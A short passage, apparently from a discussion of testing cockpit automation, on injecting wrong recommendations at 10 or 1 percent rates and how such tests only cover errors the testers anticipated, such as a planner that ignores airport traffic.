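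That is feasible for a new cockpit system at the 10 percent level, but much less so at 1 percent. Choosing which wrong recommendations to include in the test is harder, because the result covers only the kinds of error the testers thought of. A team that forgot to include airport traffic in its planner could easily forget to include it in the test.
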